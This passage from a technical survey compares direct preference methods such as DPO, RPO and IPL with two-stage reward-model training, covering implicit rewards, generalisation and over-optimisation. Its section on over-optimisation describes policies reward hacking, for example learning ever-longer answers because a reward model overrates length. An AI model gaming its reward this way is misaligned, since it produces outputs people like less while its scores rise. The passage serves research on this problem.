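$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes, so the average log-ratio of answers drawn from the reference policy must fall. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62 average −0.12, even though the preferred answer became more likely. But many developers build the reference policy by imitating only the preferred answers. If it learns them well, the average is essentially taken over preferred answers, so their average log-ratio must fall.

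This makes the fall in probability predictable, but it can still do harm. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO then shifts probability from all the recorded answers to answers that are not in the data, which could lead to overfitting. The danger probably depends on the task. When a model summarizes a Reddit post, some of the lost probability can go to other good summaries, but when it writes a proof, most alternatives to a correct one are wrong.

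RPO, a variant of DPO from 2024, adds a term that rewards imitation. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\eta\log\pi(y^+|x).$$

In the example, a policy with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.0125 has the same DPO loss as the one with 0.08 and 0.01, because the ratio between the answers is 8 in both cases. The new term favours the first policy, which keeps the preferred answer at its original probability. The preferred answer can still become less likely, because moving from the starting point to 0.08 and 0.01 lowers the total loss unless η is above about 2.6. The weight λ serves a similar purpose in DPPO and CPL.

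In the 2026 results in the table above, DPO lowered the Llama model's MATH score from 42.2 to 34.6, while RPO left it nearly unchanged at 42.6. RPO also avoided DPO's drop with the 4B model, though the size of that drop is uncertain. RPO did worse than DPO with the 1.7B model and on both conversation tests. These results fit the idea that imitating recorded answers protects correct solutions but holds a model back when it could write a better answer. However, the experiment did not report the answers' probabilities, so a fall in those probabilities may not be what hurt DPO on MATH.

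RePO does not solve this problem, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the policy lowers both scores equally, the loss stays the same.

### Preferences alongside automatic checks

By 2026, developers had a strong alternative to preferences for some of their most important tasks. Suhwan Kim and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the answer and the reward depends on the result. This method also needs no learned reward model, but it still requires reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues see preferences as the main signal for work that no program can check reliably, such as customer service, teaching and decisions about safety.

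The two kinds of signal can be combined. In the mathematics experiments, a checker marked solutions as correct or incorrect, and the direct methods trained on the resulting 63,000 pairs without generating new answers during training. Problems that the model always solved or always failed produced no pairs, so they were excluded.

Direct methods take little effort to try. OpenRLHF, a public code library for this kind of training, includes DPO, IPO and KTO, and Suhwan Kim and colleagues ran all their experiments on eight graphics cards. A developer with a checker or a collection of rated answers can therefore compare several losses before deciding whether to also train a reward model.

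## What a separate reward model still provides

Once trained, a reward model can score behaviour that nobody has labelled, including behaviour the policy produces during training. An offline direct method learns only from the recorded pairs. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from language models, which can generate new answers easily, whereas a robot has to physically carry out each new behaviour.

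### Scoring fresh outputs

It isn't obvious why fresh outputs should help, since a reward model learns from the same labels as a direct method and its scores can't add information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The two-stage method ends up with the same policy as a direct method if the reward model can express exactly the reward functions that a policy's summed log-probabilities can express, and if both stages find the exact optimum. A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference policy, as long as the policy network can represent the solution.

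They then recreated this case as closely as they could, and the two-stage method still did better. They used Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, already trained by imitation to summarise Reddit posts. From the same starting model and human comparisons, they trained both a DPO policy and a reward model, which had one extra layer. For the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Only the training pairs differed between the two versions.

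With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both versions had fewer human labels. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

The second stage here resembles DPPO, whose predictor also labels pairs for a contrastive loss. But DPPO's pairs come from previously recorded data, never from the policy it is training.

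Longer training does not explain the improvement, because both versions took the same number of steps. The amount of data also seems to matter little, since nearly tripling the training set with extra posts made almost no difference. The gain over DPO persisted even when all the labelled summaries came from the starting policy, so the reward model did not need to learn from a wide variety of sources.

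Swamy and colleagues instead favour the explanation that judging is often simpler than acting. Recognising the goal and the walls is enough to judge a route through a maze, but a policy needs the right turn at every junction to walk it. They argue that a network can learn a simple judging rule from few labels, and that the second stage then considers only policies that are best under some simple rule. A direct method searches through all policies. It could in principle restrict itself to the same small set, but they know of no practical way to do that without first training a reward model.

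This argument also counts against IPL. A Q-value includes the later consequences of an action, so a Q-function is harder to learn than a reward function, and IPL fits it directly to the labels.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as acting. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- When the policy had to write two-word summaries, the two-stage method gained only about 1 percentage point over DPO.
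- When ROUGE-L supplied the labels, it gained nothing. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a summary that a person wrote. A perfect judge would need to know that person's summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

But the second test may only show that the reward model ranked the answers badly, because it never receives the human summary as an input. A bad reward model wouldn't help on any task. Better evidence comes from a test in which reward models picked the best of several summaries. Models much smaller than the policy did about as well as models the same size as the policy, so judging summaries does seem fairly simple.

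Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to grow on tasks that require longer planning, but they did not test such tasks. The control experiments cannot settle the question either, because their reward models mostly scored fixed recordings.

Direct methods can use fresh outputs too if someone labels them, as SP3O requires in every round. The choice of outputs to show people then matters. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) draws some of the pairs from two altered versions of the current policy. One moves further from the reference policy, and the other moves back toward it. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 1. The first version gives them 0.94 and 0.06, and the second gives each 0.5.

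Feng and colleagues prove that, when pairs are chosen this way, the gradient of DPO's loss points approximately in the direction that most improves the true objective. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut labelling and computing costs by more than 40 percent when DPO ran in repeated rounds. However, the labels came from a reward model rather than people, so the saving with human labellers is unknown.

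### When the reward model or the policy is too simple

The theorems assume that the reward model and the policy have the same range. A small example shows what happens when one is too simple.

Suppose three equally common prompts each have two possible answers, A and B. A's reward is 6 higher on the first prompt, and B's is 1.5 higher on each of the other two. A policy that cannot tell the prompts apart has to pick A with the same probability on all three. On average, A's reward is (6 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1 higher. With β = 1 and a reference policy that favours neither answer, the best such policy picks A 73 percent of the time, and a two-stage method with an accurate reward model will find it.

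DPO instead matches the share of comparisons that A wins, which is

$$\frac{0.998+0.182+0.182}{3}=0.45.$$

A has one huge advantage and two small disadvantages. The huge advantage adds little more to a count of wins than a moderate one would, so DPO picks B slightly more often.

If the policy can tell the prompts apart but the reward model cannot, the reward model learns that B is slightly better on every prompt, and the second stage trains the policy to pick A 45 percent of the time on each. DPO learns the right preference for each prompt from the same labels. In this example, the two-stage method is better when the policy is too simple, and DPO is better when the reward model is too simple.

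Developers of language models often use the same architecture for the policy and the reward model, so neither case clearly applies. One approach may still need fewer labels than the other. Shi and others (2025) constructed a case where learning a separate reward model takes fewer labels, but Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this case relies on an unusual kind of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the true reward.

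### Judging unfamiliar answers

A model trained with DPO can also score answers, because its log-ratio to the reference policy is an implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this implicit reward with a separate reward model. They trained both on one of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B, and checked how often each ranked the preferred answer higher.

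On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the separate reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, and the separate model was ahead in 52 percent of the experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90 percent. The differences were modest. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward lost an average of 3 percent in accuracy on unfamiliar data, and at most 7 percent.

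They also tested whether this affects the final policy. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it write new answers, labeled those answers with either the separate reward model or the policy's own implicit reward, and repeated the process. After ordinary DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1 percent. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 percent with the separate reward model and 11.1 percent with the implicit reward.

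Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two models calculate rewards. A language model first turns a text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation. A separate reward model calculates a score from the representation of the whole answer. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so what the reward model learns about one answer carries over to others that say the same thing. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others.

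Suppose the only possible answers are "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", and people prefer "yes" to "no". With the representations held fixed, training raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no". The logits of "sure" and "never" do not change, so their probabilities rise or fall by the same factor, and the implicit reward is the same for both. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward never does better than chance on answers that were not in the training data. A separate reward model can correctly rank "sure" above "never" if the representation of "sure" resembles that of "yes".

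With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. In one experiment, a separate reward model and an implicit reward were both trained to prefer four sentences that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both ranked these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases of the same sentences, the separate reward model was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2 percent of the time.

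The next table shows accuracy in percent on more realistic data, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
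| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The separate reward model generalises much better to new wording. But after training on chat, the implicit reward was 10 points better on mathematics and code, so it does not always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The 10-point gap they found on held-out chat is also hard to reconcile with the tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data.

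One experiment gives evidence against a popular explanation for why implicit rewards judge badly, which is that the model also has to learn to write good answers. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for the separate reward model, even though the language model behind it could not produce a single correct route.

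A policy can rate every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if its total probability of a correct answer rises by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). If δ and β are both 1, an increase from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion can be enough.

This weakens part of the argument by Swamy and colleagues, who use the gap between judging answers and writing them to explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. It does not affect their main claim, because a policy has to write answers as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may explain why two-stage training produces better policies.

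None of these experiments involved robots, and the problem with wording may not occur in robotics. When a policy adds Gaussian noise to a motor command, making a command of 0.30 more likely usually makes 0.31 more likely too, whereas making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy that optimises an imperfect reward model tends to find the imperfections. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy learns to write longer and longer ones, and its score keeps rising while people like the answers less. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised against the second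 one, and tracked the gold-standard score. For reinforcement learning, the score follows a curve of the form

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero when d is about 7.4.

Direct methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' log-ratios, and SLiC, which stops pushing once the gap is large enough. For each loss they tried seven values of β, so that some policies could move much further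 from the reference policy than others.

As the policies moved further away, their win rates rose and then fell. With loose limits, performance peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure cannot explain the decline that followed. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately. IPO held up better than the other two losses, with little or no decline in the largest model.

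The curve from the earlier work also fits these win rates well, but this is weak evidence for its exact form because a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well.

The cause may differ from that in two-stage training, where the reward model gives misleading scores to answers unlike those it trained on, because direct methods don't use such scores. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which under-constrains the policy. Many policies fit the recorded pairs, including some that produce bad answers. CPL's original loss also under-constrains the policy. A length penalty did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

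They also found that, for DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking answers was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy. IPO showed a weak link, but only because larger models did better at both. An inaccurate implicit reward therefore does not prove that DPO has produced a bad policy. Accuracy matters more when researchers use the implicit reward to label new training data, as Lin and colleagues did.

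Later methods tried to constrain the policy more tightly, either by sampling its answers to measure how far it has actually moved or by making it pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues reviewed this work in 2025 and concluded that weak regularisation is only part of the problem, since DPO with an added KL penalty still did not perform as well as methods that train on fresh outputs. The problem also occurs outside text, as IPL's scores on robot tasks tended to peak early too.

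### What can be inspected and reused

A developer can test a reward model before any policy exists, for example by checking that it scores a fall below a safe landing. The model can also rank a finished policy's outputs or train a different policy. Direct methods produce less that can be tested or reused, and what they produce depends on the method.

| Method | What one can recover | Scores single steps | Still valid if the dynamics change |
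|---|---|---|---|
| IPL | A reward, Q minus the discounted value of the next state | Yes | In principle |
| CPL | The optimal advantage, α log π | Yes | No |
| DPPO | The predictor's score for a segment | No | Possibly, for whole segments |
| OPPO | The distance from a trajectory's summary to z* | No | Doubtful |

The toy robot example shows why it matters whether a method recovers a reward or an advantage. Originally, stepping first returns 3.8 and lunging first returns only 3, because the lunge leaves the robot off balance. Suppose engineers add a stabiliser that lets the robot earn 2 on its second move even after a lunge. Lunging first now returns 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 and is the better choice.

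If IPL has learned the original Q-values, its implicit reward for the lunge is 3 − 0.9 × 0 = 3. A new policy trained on the implicit rewards would learn to lunge, which is now the better choice. CPL's advantage for the lunge is −0.8 (with a small α), which includes the effect of losing balance, so a new policy trained on CPL's advantages would keep stepping.

Whether a learned reward transfers depends on how people made the comparisons as well as on the method. If people judge by regret, even a separate reward model learns something close to the advantage, so using one doesn't guarantee better transfer.

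IPL's reward is also harder to transfer than it looks from the formula. It has to be computed from the old Q-function and the old next states, which cover only recorded behaviour. To score anything new, a developer would have to train a separate reward model on the implicit rewards. Because the penalty affects how credit is split between steps, an auditor should not read a single step's value as what people thought of that step.

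OPPO is the hardest method to audit. Its distances can rank recordings, but a short distance to z* does not indicate expert behaviour. DPPO's predictor is more useful because it could rank segments from a new policy or serve as a reward, as it did for PPO in the language test.

For text, DPO's implicit reward can pick the best of several answers, but not as well as a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues found that the separate model did this best, followed by a policy trained without a reference and then DPO. Letting a DPO policy choose among its own answers still improved its win rate.

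### Reward models are poor proxies too

The usual objection is that separate reward models are unreliable too. Assmus and colleagues recommend treating them as "semi-quantitative evaluation tools" because they overfit, are applied to data unlike their training data, and have no ground truth to be checked against. The accuracy figures above support this recommendation. The separate models trained on chat ranked only two thirds of the paraphrased or translated pairs correctly, compared with half for guessing, and those trained on mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code.

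Feng and colleagues also warn that approximate reward models may not lead a policy towards what people value. They make the same criticism of DPO because it fits its implicit reward to the same kind of labels with the same loss, which measures how well a model predicts comparisons and does not directly measure how well a policy behaves.
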